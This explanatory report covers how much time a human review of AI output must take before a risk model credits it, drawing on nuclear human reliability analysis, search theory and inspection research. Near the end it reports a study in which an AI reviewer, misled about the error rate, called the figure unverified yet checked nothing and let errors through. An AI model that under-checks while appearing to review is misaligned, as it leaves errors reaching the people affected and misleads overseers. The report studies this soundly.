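# How much time a human review must take before a risk model may count it

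## Why a risk model needs to know how long a review takes

Organisations that use AI systems often have a person check the output before it takes effect. For example, a clinician reads the system's finding, or a caseworker confirms its decision on a benefit claim. Risk modellers usually lower their estimate of the risk when there is such a check, because the reviewer should catch some of the system's errors. This reduction is the *reliability credit*. Its size should depend on how good the check is, and a four-second check is unlikely to be as good as a ten-minute one. Modellers therefore need to work out how long a reviewer must spend on each item before any credit is justified, and how much credit a given amount of time should earn.

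Most of the tools for this come from nuclear engineering. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a quantitative way to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* traces these questions to a 1981 definition by Kaplan and Garrick, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks them about American power reactors. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the analyst starts from an event that challenges the plant and draws an event tree, a branching diagram of what may follow. The path the accident takes depends on whether the safety systems work and on what the operators do. The analyst then uses a fault tree to break each system's failure down into smaller failures, until they reach events for which data exist. The NRC's glossary of risk terms gives unavailable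 equipment and human error as typical events at the bottom of a fault tree.

Human reliability analysis (HRA) supplies the figures for human errors. Its main figure is the *human error probability*, the chance that a person fails at a defined task. Wreathall dates HRA's development from the Reactor Safety Study, an American study of reactor accidents done in the early 1970s. In a recent method, the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), the analyst asks how a task could fail at the stages of noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. The analyst sets a base error rate from the complexity of the task, the familiarity of the situation and the quality of the information, and scales it up for seventeen other factors, such as training and fatigue.

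### How a review step enters the model

Reviewing AI output is one more human task, and the failure that matters is missing a mistake that is there. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that a reviewer catches an error that is present, so the human error probability for review is 1 − d. Suppose a system produces V items in some period and a share p of them contain an error. Some of those errors will pass review. These are the *escaped errors*:

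escaped errors = V × p × (1 − d)

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI-assisted submissions to patent offices, courts and journals, uses the same expression. For a single item, the expression reduces to the error rate times (1 − d).

If 5% of 1,000 items are wrong, a reviewer with a detection probability of 0.90 misses 5 of the 50 errors, and one with a detection probability of 0.80 misses 10. That ten-point drop doubles the number of errors that escape. A drop from 0.30 to 0.20 raises the number by only a seventh, from 35 to 40. A small overestimate of detection therefore does the most proportional damage when the assumed figure is high. If the reviewer approves everything unread, all 50 errors escape and the risk model should give the review no credit.

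Nuclear analysts are similarly tempted to give too much credit for recovery, which means a crew noticing and correcting its own failure. The NRC lets them credit recovery only if there is a way back to the correct path, some cue reveals the failure, at least one person has the job of watching for that cue, and the cue comes early enough to leave adequate time. The NRC also warns against using a generic recovery factor to lower the error probability, and against counting the same check twice, because much of its error data already comes from people who verify their own work or have a colleague do it. Likewise, if a company measures an AI system's error rate after human review, that rate already includes the benefit of the review, and the company cannot subtract it again.

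How much can rest on an assumed figure is clear from work by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*. Their framework, READY, finds how much of an AI agent's work a company must send to people in order to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tried it on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical-audit cases. In each case the agent searches a patient's record, answers a question (for example, whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan) and states its confidence. Answers above a confidence threshold go straight through and the rest go to a human reviewer. If c is the share that goes straight through, a the success rate within that share, and h the success rate of the human path, then

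reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

No clinician reviewed the routed cases, so Chatrath and colleagues had to assume a value for h. They used 0.90, then repeated the analysis with other values. For each value, they chose thresholds for 31 reliability targets on each of the 16 systems, which makes 496 policies. They picked each threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Assumed success of human review | Mean share of cases sent to review | Highest target reached by a policy that still let the agent decide some cases |
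|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 76.3% | 0.775 |
| 0.85 | 65.1% | 0.805 |
| 0.90 | 53.0% | 0.850 or more |
| 0.95 | 44.6% | 0.850 or more |
| 1.00 | 38.9% | 0.850 or more |

(The targets stopped at 0.85, hence "or more".)

The agents' answers are identical in every row. Lowering the assumed success of review from 0.90 to 0.80 added 23 percentage points to the mean review burden and capped the reliability of any deploying policy at 0.775. At 0.80, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a human, which is a way to meet a target without using the agent's decisions.

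The reason is plain arithmetic. Say the cases that go straight through succeed 74% of the time and the target is 78%. If human review succeeds 90% of the time, a quarter of the cases must go to review. If it succeeds 80% of the time, two thirds must. (This holds the 74% fixed. In practice it would rise somewhat as the agent kept only its most confident answers.)

Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the weakest human review with which each system would still qualify. At a target of 0.76, the minimum was 0.661 for GPT-5.5 and 0.890 for GPT-5.6-Luna. A hospital that chose Luna assuming 0.90 would have a margin of one percentage point.

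Their h is the chance that a case ends up right after a human has handled it. Unlike the detection probability, it includes cases the agent had right and the reviewer only had to leave alone. It still depends on how long the review takes, but the set-up again treats it as a constant, whether the clinician spends a minute or an hour on the record.

### Time available, time required and time spent

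HRA does deal with time, though mostly with two kinds of it. *Time available* is the time before the decision must be made or harm occurs. *Time required* is the time a competent person needs to do the task. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe a workshop on how to estimate the two for reactor operators. Both vary, so analysts give each a probability distribution. The chance of running out of time is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, and the NRC combines it with the chance of an ordinary mistake:

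P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Here Pt is the chance of running out of time, and Pc is the chance of failing through human error when time is sufficient. Suppose the plant allows 30 minutes for an action. The median crew needs 15, but about one crew in twelve needs more than 30, so Pt is about 0.08. With a Pc of 0.01, the overall error probability is about 0.09, nearly all of it from crews that run out of time. The NRC recommends the lognormal, a skewed distribution, for time required because a few crews often take far longer than the rest.

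This calculation omits a third quantity, the *time spent*, which is the time a reviewer actually gives to one item. The omission probably does little harm in a control room. The NRC counts the time required up to the point where the plant reaches the desired condition, and instruments would show if a crew stopped before then. Reviews have no such instruments, and an approval looks the same after four seconds as after forty minutes.

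A reviewer might have an hour for an item, need ten minutes to check it properly, and click "approve" after four seconds. Pt is close to zero because an hour is ample, and Pc assumes sufficient time. The method's penalty for time pressure doesn't apply either, because the reviewer has more than 59 minutes left. An analyst who used these figures would credit a careful review that never took place. The minimum per item therefore has to apply to time spent, though the time required is the natural basis for setting it.

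The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes meaningful from symbolic oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It considers oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and otherwise a procedural formality or a "symbolic gesture". One of the paper's examples is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

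The EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time", which depends on the task. Confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. The recommendation is sensible, but it includes neither a figure nor a method for finding one. The formula for escaped errors takes numbers, so somebody has to translate "meaningful" review into a value of d before a risk analyst can use it.

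### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Even conscientious reviewers run into a limit on hours. Naito writes it as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is again the number of items in a period, L is the reviewer time one item needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but setting L is difficult. An organisation that has never fixed a time per item will always appear to satisfy the inequality, however much work comes in, because its reviewers can always go faster.

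Suppose four reviewers each have six hours a day for reviewing, or 1,440 minutes in total. Each item needs 12 minutes, and 120 items arrive each day, so the team is at full capacity. Five percent of the items, or six a day, contain an error. A 12-minute review catches 80% of errors, so the team catches 4.8 a day on average and misses 1.2.

Suppose the volume doubles to 240 items and nobody joins the team. The work now needs 2,880 minutes, and the reviewers still have 1,440. They could let a backlog grow by 120 items a day. They could review half the items properly and approve the rest unread. All six errors in the unread half would then escape, plus the usual 1.2 from the other half, for a total of 7.2. Or they could spend six minutes on each item, which is probably what a manager would ask for, since every item would still get a review.

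The result of the six-minute policy depends on the share of errors a six-minute review catches, which nobody in this example has measured. If it catches 80%, as the 12-minute reviews did, 2.4 errors escape each day. If it catches 40%, 7.2 escape, as many as when the team ignored half the items. If six minutes is too short to find anything, all 12 errors escape. An analyst who left the detection probability at 0.80 because a person still looks at every item would report 2.4 in all three cases.

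The team would get little warning from its own records. At 40% detection it catches 4.8 errors a day, the same as before the volume doubled, but six times as many escape. Naito makes the general point that an institution observes and reacts to only the errors that somebody detects.

A sudden doubling is plausible. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. He also cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less often valid. If the load keeps compounding, hiring only delays the overrun. Naito calculates that when load grows 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays it by 2.6 years.

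### Three ways to tie credit to time

A risk model can treat review time in three main ways. A *sharp cutoff* gives no credit to a review shorter than a set time and a fixed credit to any longer one. A *graded discount* raises the credit continuously with time spent, following a detection curve, which plots detection probability against time. The third approach bases credit on measured detection instead of time, for instance on how many *seeded errors* (known errors placed among the real items) the reviewer catches.

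We found no published standard that derives a minimum time per item for people overseeing AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to monitor a high-risk system and deal with anomalies, but it sets no time for doing so. The case for each answer therefore relies on evidence from reliability engineering, testing and medicine, and on recent work on AI oversight.

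## Deriving a minimum from the detection curve, complexity and severity

To set a minimum review time, an analyst needs a detection curve and could take one from either of two research traditions. Psychologists have timed people making quick choices, and operations researchers have studied people searching for things such as submarines and flaws in glass. Their curves are similar in the middle but differ at the ends. In the laboratory, accuracy doesn't improve in the first moments and eventually reaches a ceiling, whereas in the simplest search theory every second helps and a searcher who keeps looking eventually finds everything.

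### Speed and accuracy in the laboratory

People who answer faster make more mistakes. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration for choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by how long they took. Researchers now commonly fit such data with an exponential approach to a limit, for which Heitz cites a 1977 paper by Wickelgren:

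sensitivity(t) = A × (1 − exp(−(t − t₀)/τ)) for t above t₀, and zero before

Sensitivity is how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart, and it is zero for someone who guesses. The intercept t₀ is the time a person needs before they can do better than chance. Sensitivity then rises towards a ceiling, A, and a larger τ means a slower rise.

A detection curve's starting point, rate of rise and ceiling can vary separately. Heitz and Engle showed people strings of letters such as HHSHH and asked them to identify the middle letter, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. At the shortest deadlines, people with low and high working memory both performed at about chance. Given enough time, both groups reached about the same ceiling. The low-memory group's accuracy rose more slowly, which a test at a single speed could not have shown.

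An organisation could trace a curve for its own reviewers in the same way, by mixing seeded errors with clean items and varying the time it allows. Heitz considers three time limits enough to describe the curve mathematically, though many experimenters use five to eight. Heitz also recommends testing the limits in random order so that practice does not distort the result.

Ordinary work logs are a poor substitute for an experiment that varies the deadline. Heitz simulated an experiment in which longer deadlines raised accuracy from 50% to 70% to 90%. Within any one deadline, however, accuracy could rise, stay flat or fall with response time, depending on whether wrong answers were slower or faster than right ones. Review logs could mislead in the same way, because a reviewer may spend several minutes on a difficult item and still miss the problem.

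### Searching for something that may not be there

Search theory began in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group during the Second World War, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). Its standard detection law goes back to Koopman's *Search and Screening* (1946):

detection(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

The law follows from assuming that a searcher who has not yet found the target has the same chance of finding it in the next second, however long they have already looked. Here τ is the average time to find a target that is present. If τ is 40 seconds, the searcher finds 63% of targets within 40 seconds and 86% within 80. The curve rises from the moment the search starts and approaches 100%. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves a related result, that under optimal search plans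 the chance of detection tends to one as the search time grows without limit.

A constant chance of detection describes a reviewer who looks around at random and forgets where they have looked, whereas a systematic reviewer covers each place once. NASA's *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets* uses these two extremes to bracket the possible results. Suppose a complete pass over an item takes 40 seconds and the reviewer recognises any error they look at. A systematic reviewer has a 50% chance of finding the error by 20 seconds, and a random one by 28 seconds. For a 95% chance, the systematic reviewer needs 38 seconds and the random one needs 120. The choice of search model therefore matters most when the risk model requires a high chance of detection.

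In *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), De Guenin considered the exponential law fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others. The law seems to work quite well for industrial inspection. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger note in *Two-component model of security inspection* that the random model usually fits inspection data.

An inspector must find a suspicious spot and then decide whether it is a fault. *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975), Drury's study of flat glass, tested these two abilities separately. In one experiment, inspectors searched sheets of glass for known defects. In another, they were shown a small dot and judged whether it was above or below the required standard. Drury then used the results to predict performance in the factory.

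Koller, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, give the resulting equation:

detection by time t = P × (1 − exp(−(t − t₀)/τ))

This equation is the laboratory curve with a delay, t₀, and a ceiling, P. The delay is the time spent on everything except searching, such as recognising the object, deciding and pressing the button. The ceiling is the share of threats the screener detects overall. Koller and colleagues fitted the equation to 193 airport screeners, each of whom judged 256 X-ray images of bags. The average r², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.96 for correct detections and 0.91 for false alarms. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that across 11 data sets the correlation between model and data was above 0.8 in all but one case.

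These fits are weaker support than they look, because each is to a cumulative curve, which can only rise, and smooth rising curves are easy to match. The screeners also chose when to answer, and Koller and colleagues took P from the overall hit rate, so the misses that set this ceiling include threats a screener could have found by looking longer. A test that fixed the time per item would separate those from the threats a screener could never have recognised.

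Still, an equation with a delay and a ceiling seems the better starting point for modeling the review of AI output. The delay accounts for the time a reviewer needs to understand what the item is supposed to say, and the ceiling accounts for errors that a reviewer without the relevant knowledge would miss however long they looked.

### Subtracting lucky rejections

A reviewer who rejects 10% of items at random, without reading them, will stop about 10% of the errors and reject about 10% of the correct items. Rejecting more items at random raises both rates equally, so a detection curve for a risk model must subtract the false alarm rate from the share of errors caught.

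Let H be the share of wrong items the reviewer rejects and F the share of correct items they reject. If the reviewer either finds the error or guesses, then

D = (H − F) / (1 − F)

Someone who rejects at random has H equal to F, so D is zero. A reviewer who rejects 46% of the wrong items and 10% of the correct ones has a D of 0.40. Psychologists often prefer d′, which is also zero for guessing but treats a reviewer's suspicion as a matter of degree.

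A change in the catch rate alone can be misleading. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues analysed certified screeners who worked for four hours, or 1,000 images. Between the first hour and the fourth, the screeners caught fewer threats but also raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity stayed the same, but they had become less willing to reject a bag. Similarly, a reviewer who became more willing to reject would catch more errors and raise more false alarms without getting better at telling errors from correct work.

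False alarms also limit what extra time can achieve. See and colleagues warn that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. If false alarms keep rising after detection levels off, D eventually falls.

### One curve, two minimums

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A reviewer checks a short AI-written summary that contains at most one error, and rejects it only after finding that error, so there are no false alarms to subtract. The detection curve is

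D(t) = 0.9 × (1 − exp(−(t − 10)/40)) after 10 seconds, and zero before

Suppose 2% of the summaries contain an error, which makes 200 errors in every 10,000 summaries.

| Time spent per summary | Detection probability | Errors that escape, per 10,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or less | 0 | 200 |
| 15 seconds | 0.11 | 179 |
| 30 seconds | 0.35 | 129 |
| 60 seconds | 0.64 | 72 |
| 120 seconds | 0.84 | 32 |
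| Unlimited | 0.90 | 20 |

The *chance-level time* is the longest time at which a reviewer still does no better than guessing. Here it is 10 seconds. It comes from the curve alone, so the severity of a missed error does not move it. An error might cost ten dollars or a life, and a reviewer who has not yet understood the summary will miss it either way. (Test designers have a similar problem when they set response-time thresholds to identify examinees who guess.)

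The chance-level time is hard to measure because detection just above it is so low. Suppose a reviewer who spends 15 seconds also rejects 10% of summaries at random. They would reject about 20% of the wrong summaries and 10% of the correct ones. A tester needs roughly 200 seeded errors and as many clean summaries to have an 80% chance of showing that these rates differ at the 5% significance level. A much smaller test would probably miss this difference, and the tester might then report that 15 seconds is no better than guessing.

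The *sufficient time* is the shortest time at which detection reaches the level the risk model needs, and here severity matters a great deal. Let p be the share of items that contain an error and r the share of all items that may go out with an undetected error. The reviewer must then catch at least

D* = 1 − r/p

With the illustrative curve, this takes

t* = 10 + 40 × ln(0.9 / (0.9 − D*)) seconds

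If the organisation can tolerate escapes in 1% of summaries, the reviewer must catch half of the errors, and 42 seconds are enough. If it can tolerate only 0.4%, the reviewer must catch 80%, which takes 98 seconds. A tolerance of 0.1% would require 95% detection, which no review of any length achieves, because this reviewer never catches more than 90% of errors and the escape rate therefore cannot fall below 0.2%. The required time rises steeply as the tolerance approaches that limit, to 153 seconds at 0.25% and 218 seconds at 0.21%.

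Severity enters through r. If the organisation sets a limit on the expected harm per item, then

r = tolerable harm per item / harm from one escaped error

An error ten times as harmful therefore cuts r to a tenth. In the example, that could turn a 42-second requirement into one that nobody can meet. The organisation would have to change something other than the review time, for example by improving the AI system until only 0.5% of summaries contained an error. A tolerance of 0.1% would then require 80% detection, which again takes 98 seconds.

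The system's error rate, p, therefore needs to be estimated as carefully as the detection curve. At a tolerance of 0.4%, lowering p from 2% to 1% shortens the sufficient review time from 98 seconds to 54, while raising it from 2% to 4% makes the target unreachable. An organisation that tests its AI system on easy cases and underestimates p will set a minimum that is too short.

Both minimums apply to each item, because an average can hide a violation. A reviewer who spends 60 seconds on every summary catches 64% of the errors. One who spends two minutes on half of the summaries and approves the rest unread also averages 60 seconds, but catches only 42%.

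In a review lasting between 10 and 42 seconds, the reviewer catches some errors, but too few to meet even the loosest of the three tolerances. A 30-second review catches about a third of the errors. The main difference between a sharp cutoff and a graded discount is whether the model should give such a review no credit or about a third credit.

### What complexity does to the curve

Different kinds of complexity affect different parts of the detection curve, so "complex items need longer" is too vague to calculate with. If the reviewer has to read more before any error could stand out, such as a longer case history, the delay grows. If the error is harder to find among the details, τ grows. If the reviewer doesn't know enough to recognise the error even when looking straight at it, the ceiling falls.

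The table changes one number of the illustrative curve at a time and keeps the 2% error rate.

| Change | Chance-level time | Sufficient time, 1% tolerated | Sufficient time, 0.4% tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 42 s | 98 s |
| More to read first (delay 30 s) | 30 s | 62 s | 118 s |
| Harder search (τ = 80 s) | 10 s | 75 s | 186 s |
| Missing knowledge (ceiling 0.7) | 10 s | 60 s | Impossible |

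A longer delay adds the same 20 seconds to every figure. A slower search adds more time as the tolerance tightens. Missing knowledge adds only 18 seconds to the looser requirement but makes the stricter one impossible to meet. Allowing more time for every difficult item will therefore sometimes waste it, so an organisation has to find out which kind of difficulty it has.

Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger make much the same distinction. They call the rising part of the curve resource-limited, because the inspector misses things for lack of effort or time. On the flat part, which they call data-limited, the inspector makes the wrong decision from the information in view, and more time does not help.

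They also compared 82 screeners who had trained on a computer-based system with 334 who had not. All judged 40 X-ray images, half of which contained an improvised explosive device. The trained screeners scored 50% higher on a measure that combines hits and false alarms, and when they found a device they took 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the untrained screeners. In the two-component model, the saving came from both faster searching and faster recognition. In the study by Koller and colleagues, training affected the non-search time for all four kinds of threat, but the search time only for explosive devices and the mixed "other" category. A minimum time therefore depends on the kind of reviewer as well as the kind of item. If an organisation measures the curve on its specialists and then gives the work to novices, both the times and the ceiling could be wrong.

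The illustration's ceiling of 0.9 looks high for a difficult review. See and colleagues put typical error rates at 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks. They give one in a thousand as the minimum, which applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject decisions. For liquid penetrant testing, in which an inspector looks for dye that has seeped into surface cracks, they cite studies with detection of around 50%. These figures describe inspections as people actually carry them out, so some of the misses may come from haste.

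### Estimating the time from the material

An organisation without a measured curve can roughly estimate the minimum from the amount of material. If reviewers read 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading, a 400-word summary from the AI system takes them 100 seconds. If they must also check five statements against a source, at 30 seconds each, the total is 250 seconds.

Reading time sets an upper limit on detection. This reviewer needs 100 seconds to read all 400 words, so in four seconds they can read 16. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, and they can only spot it by reading the words that contain it, they have at most a 4% chance of finding it in four seconds and at most a 50% chance in 50 seconds. The 100 seconds are not a chance-level time, because the error might be in the opening sentence, where a reviewer could see it almost at once. The limit is higher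 for someone who skims or who knows where the errors tend to be. It doesn't account for errors the reviewer misses in the words they do read, but an analyst can use it to reject an implausible detection figure without running an experiment.

For some errors, the reading time does act as a delay. A reviewer cannot tell that the summary omits a drug allergy until they have read the patient's record and most of the summary. They also cannot notice a contradiction between the first and last paragraphs until they reach the last one.

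Checking usually takes longer than reading. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work. Human experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and reviewing a finished one took 109. The 109 minutes were spent grading, so a reviewer at work may need a different amount of time, but a minimum of a few minutes would be hard to defend for outputs of that size.

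Like any estimate of time required, this one needs a spread as well as an average.

### Letting costs decide

The tolerable-risk rule requires someone to first set a limit on escaped errors. Inspection researchers have also derived working speeds from costs. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies that found similar results whatever the product, and gives a method for finding the most economical speed. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* balances the cost of time against the cost of errors for inspectors who search systematically.

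Lijo applies this reasoning to people who check AI drafts. A draft contains an error with probability q. The worker checks it for V minutes and finds the error, if there is one, with probability s = 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is present. An error the worker finds takes R minutes to repair. A missed error later costs somebody c minutes. The expected cost, in minutes, is

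V + q × [s × R + (1 − s) × c]

Another minute of checking is worthwhile while it saves more than a minute of expected later work. The saving from additional checking, per minute, is (q × (c − R)/κ) × exp(−V/κ), which shrinks as the worker goes on. The worker should stop when it reaches one:

V* = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, even the start of a check costs more than it saves, and V* is zero.

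In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of the drafts contain an error, the worker should check each one for about 12 minutes. Raising the loss from a missed error tenfold, to 6,000 minutes, lengthens the check to about 24 minutes. The check time grows with the logarithm of severity, so each further tenfold increase adds about 11 or 12 minutes.

Under this rule, the share of drafts that go out with an error equals q† for any AI system error rate above q†. Reducing the system's error rate from 10% to 1% would save the worker about 11.5 minutes a draft but still leave 0.85% of drafts with an undetected error.

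Without a delay or a ceiling, the tolerable-risk formula becomes t* = τ × ln(p/r), which is Lijo's formula with r in place of q†. The two rules differ in where the tolerable escape rate comes from. A regulator or risk owner sets r, while q† follows from the price of the reviewer's time.

The two rules give different results when checking becomes harder. Suppose κ doubles from 5 to 10 minutes while c stays at 600. Lijo's rule lengthens the check from 12 minutes to 18 and lets the escape rate double to 1.7%, because catching each error now takes longer. A fixed limit of 0.85% would require 25 minutes. The fixed limit is the better rule for a risk model that covers harm to patients or benefit claimants, who should not have to accept more errors because checking takes longer.

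### The assumptions behind Lijo's rule

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repaired drafts are sound, and that the worker knows the true error rate. Lijo also assumes that the worker commits to V minutes in advance and does not stop at the first error, and that a lost minute counts the same no matter who loses it.

Most of the result depends on the exponential curve. Lijo tried two alternatives in which the chance of finding an error changes as the search goes on. The logarithmic rule failed for both, and the escape rate varied with q. Letting the worker stop at the first error affected the result less. With q at 10%, for example, the escape rate was 0.77% instead of 0.85%.

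The missing ceiling on detection may matter more for a safety case. Suppose the worker can never catch more than 90% of errors, as in the earlier illustration. The cost-minimising review times hardly change, at 11.8 and 23.4 minutes for the two assumed losses from a missed error. But when that loss is 6,000 minutes, 1.08% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.08%, 13 times as many. The cost-minimising rule still gives a plausible review time, whereas the tolerable-risk rule would have shown that no review time could meet a limit of 0.08%.

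A delay, by contrast, makes very short reviews wasteful. Suppose the illustrative curve applies, with its 10-second delay, the error rate is 2%, and everyone's time is valued equally. If a missed error takes up less than about 70 minutes more than a repaired one, total time is lowest with no review at all. Above that threshold, the review that minimizes total time lasts at least 35 seconds, so a review of 5 or 20 seconds is never the best choice. This gives an economic argument for a minimum well above the chance-level time.

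The worker also has to know q, the error rate. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the rate is 1% when it is really 10% would check for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and 8.5% of the drafts would go out with an error. With missed errors counted, underestimating the error rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes a draft, while overestimating it tenfold loses only about 7. This part of the argument is more robust than the formula, because Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a worker who trusts the AI too much never checks longer, and never lets fewer errors through, than one who knows the true rate.

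To justify no review at all, an organisation needs evidence that q is below q†. By Lijo's calculation, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3/q† audited drafts without a single error, or 352 drafts for a q† of 0.85%.

### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reviewed short draft briefs with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could check the figures by looking up lines of the companies' accounts, and the test counted these lookups instead of minutes. Nine lookups covered every line.

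Lijo traced a detection curve by fixing the number of lookups and giving the reviewer 25 faulty drafts at each level. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An exponential curve fitted these results slightly better than a straight line, but the fit was loose: it predicts 62% for three lookups, compared with the observed 48%. The perfect score at nine lookups is what a systematic search of a short list should give, and it differs from Koopman's law, under which some errors always remain.

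In another part of the experiment, the reviewer chose how much to look up. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it let through as 600, so a full check was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong. In 120 reviews, Lijo told it the true error rate. The average number of lookups rose with that rate, as the model predicts, but hardly any individual review followed the predicted curve. In 96% of these reviews, the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of the reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half covered every line, and at 10% and above, all of them did.

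Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true figure, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In many reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Across the arms of this test, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked at a line exposing the error, and all 16 escapes came from reviews where it looked at no such line.

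The experiment tested one AI model whose instructions stated its costs, and Lijo notes that it provides no direct evidence about people. A human reviewer may look straight at an error and miss it, which the model never did. But the model's all-or-nothing checking gives an analyst a reason to look at the spread of review times before applying a detection curve.

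## The case for a sharp cutoff

A sharp cutoff needs a minimum review time, T, and a detection probability that the risk model assigns to every review lasting at least T. For the short AI-written summaries in the earlier illustration, an organisation could set T at 60 seconds and assign 0.64, the detection probability of a 60-second review.

This rule gives almost every review too little credit, which is better in a safety argument than giving too much. A 30-second review catches 35% of errors but gets no credit, so for 10,000 summaries the model's estimate is 200 escaped errors when the true figure is 129. A two-minute review catches 84% but gets credit for 64%, so the estimate is 72 escaped errors instead of 32. The model never underestimates escaped errors as long as detection doesn't fall again after 60 seconds and nobody has overestimated detection at 60 seconds.

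The rule also requires less evidence than estimating a whole detection curve, because the analyst only has to measure detection at T. Suppose reviewers who spend 60 seconds on each summary catch 32 of 50 seeded errors. A cautious analyst could assign a detection probability of 0.50, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The rule is easy to enforce too. Software can disable the "approve" button for the first 60 seconds, and an auditor can count the reviews that were shorter than that.

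A cutoff ignores little real detection when reviewers either check an item properly or barely look at it, because few reviews fall in between. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment mostly behaved this way.

If the organisation sets the cutoff too early, though, the model understates the risk. Suppose the organisation assigns 0.64 to every review of 30 seconds or more. Reviewers who stop at 30 seconds then let through 129 errors, while the model's figure is 72. The argument from caution therefore works only if the cutoff is late and the credit is low.

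### Time levels in nuclear risk analysis

SPAR-H, a simplified method for the NRC's risk analysts, contains a cutoff of this kind. The analyst starts from a base error probability, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and procedures. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that "diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, from interpreting information to deciding to act. Reviewing an AI system's output would therefore be mostly diagnosis.

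One of the factors is available time. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) matches the levels of this factor to entries in THERP, an older handbook that gives the chance of a failed diagnosis at various times after an abnormal event begins.

| Level | Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Error probability | Matching time in THERP |
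|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Too short to diagnose the problem at all | None | 1.0 | 1 minute |
| Barely adequate | About two thirds of the average time required | 10 | 0.1 | 20 minutes |
| Nominal | Sufficient on average | 1 | 0.01 | 30 minutes |
| Extra | One to two times nominal, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 hour |
| Expansive | More than twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 day |

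The top row is the cutoff, where a crew with inadequate time fails however good its training and procedures are. Below it, credit rises in steps. The 1995 version was closer to a pure cutoff. For a task with little threat or stress, failure was certain if time was inadequate, the error probability was 0.01 if time was adequate, and extra time did not lower it further. That version defined adequate time as 30 minutes, based on a general rule about how long operators should have before they must act. In 1999, the developers added multipliers for better-than-nominal conditions, including extra time.

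Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, object to both ends of the scale. THERP has an entry for ten minutes, between those for one minute and 20 minutes, with an error probability of 0.5. SPAR-H leaves it out, and they could find no argument for doing so. An analyst whose crew has ten minutes must therefore choose between certain failure and an error probability of 0.1, a fifth of THERP's figure. Laumann and Rasmussen suggest adding a level called extreme time pressure, with a multiplier of 50, which would restore the 0.5.

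At the other end, they find the multiplier of 0.01 very optimistic, and the lowest on their own list is 0.1. They offer these changes as work in progress. In support, they cite a comparison by Reer and Sträter in which every method set the error probability at 0.5 for the first minutes of an event, though the number of minutes varied by method.

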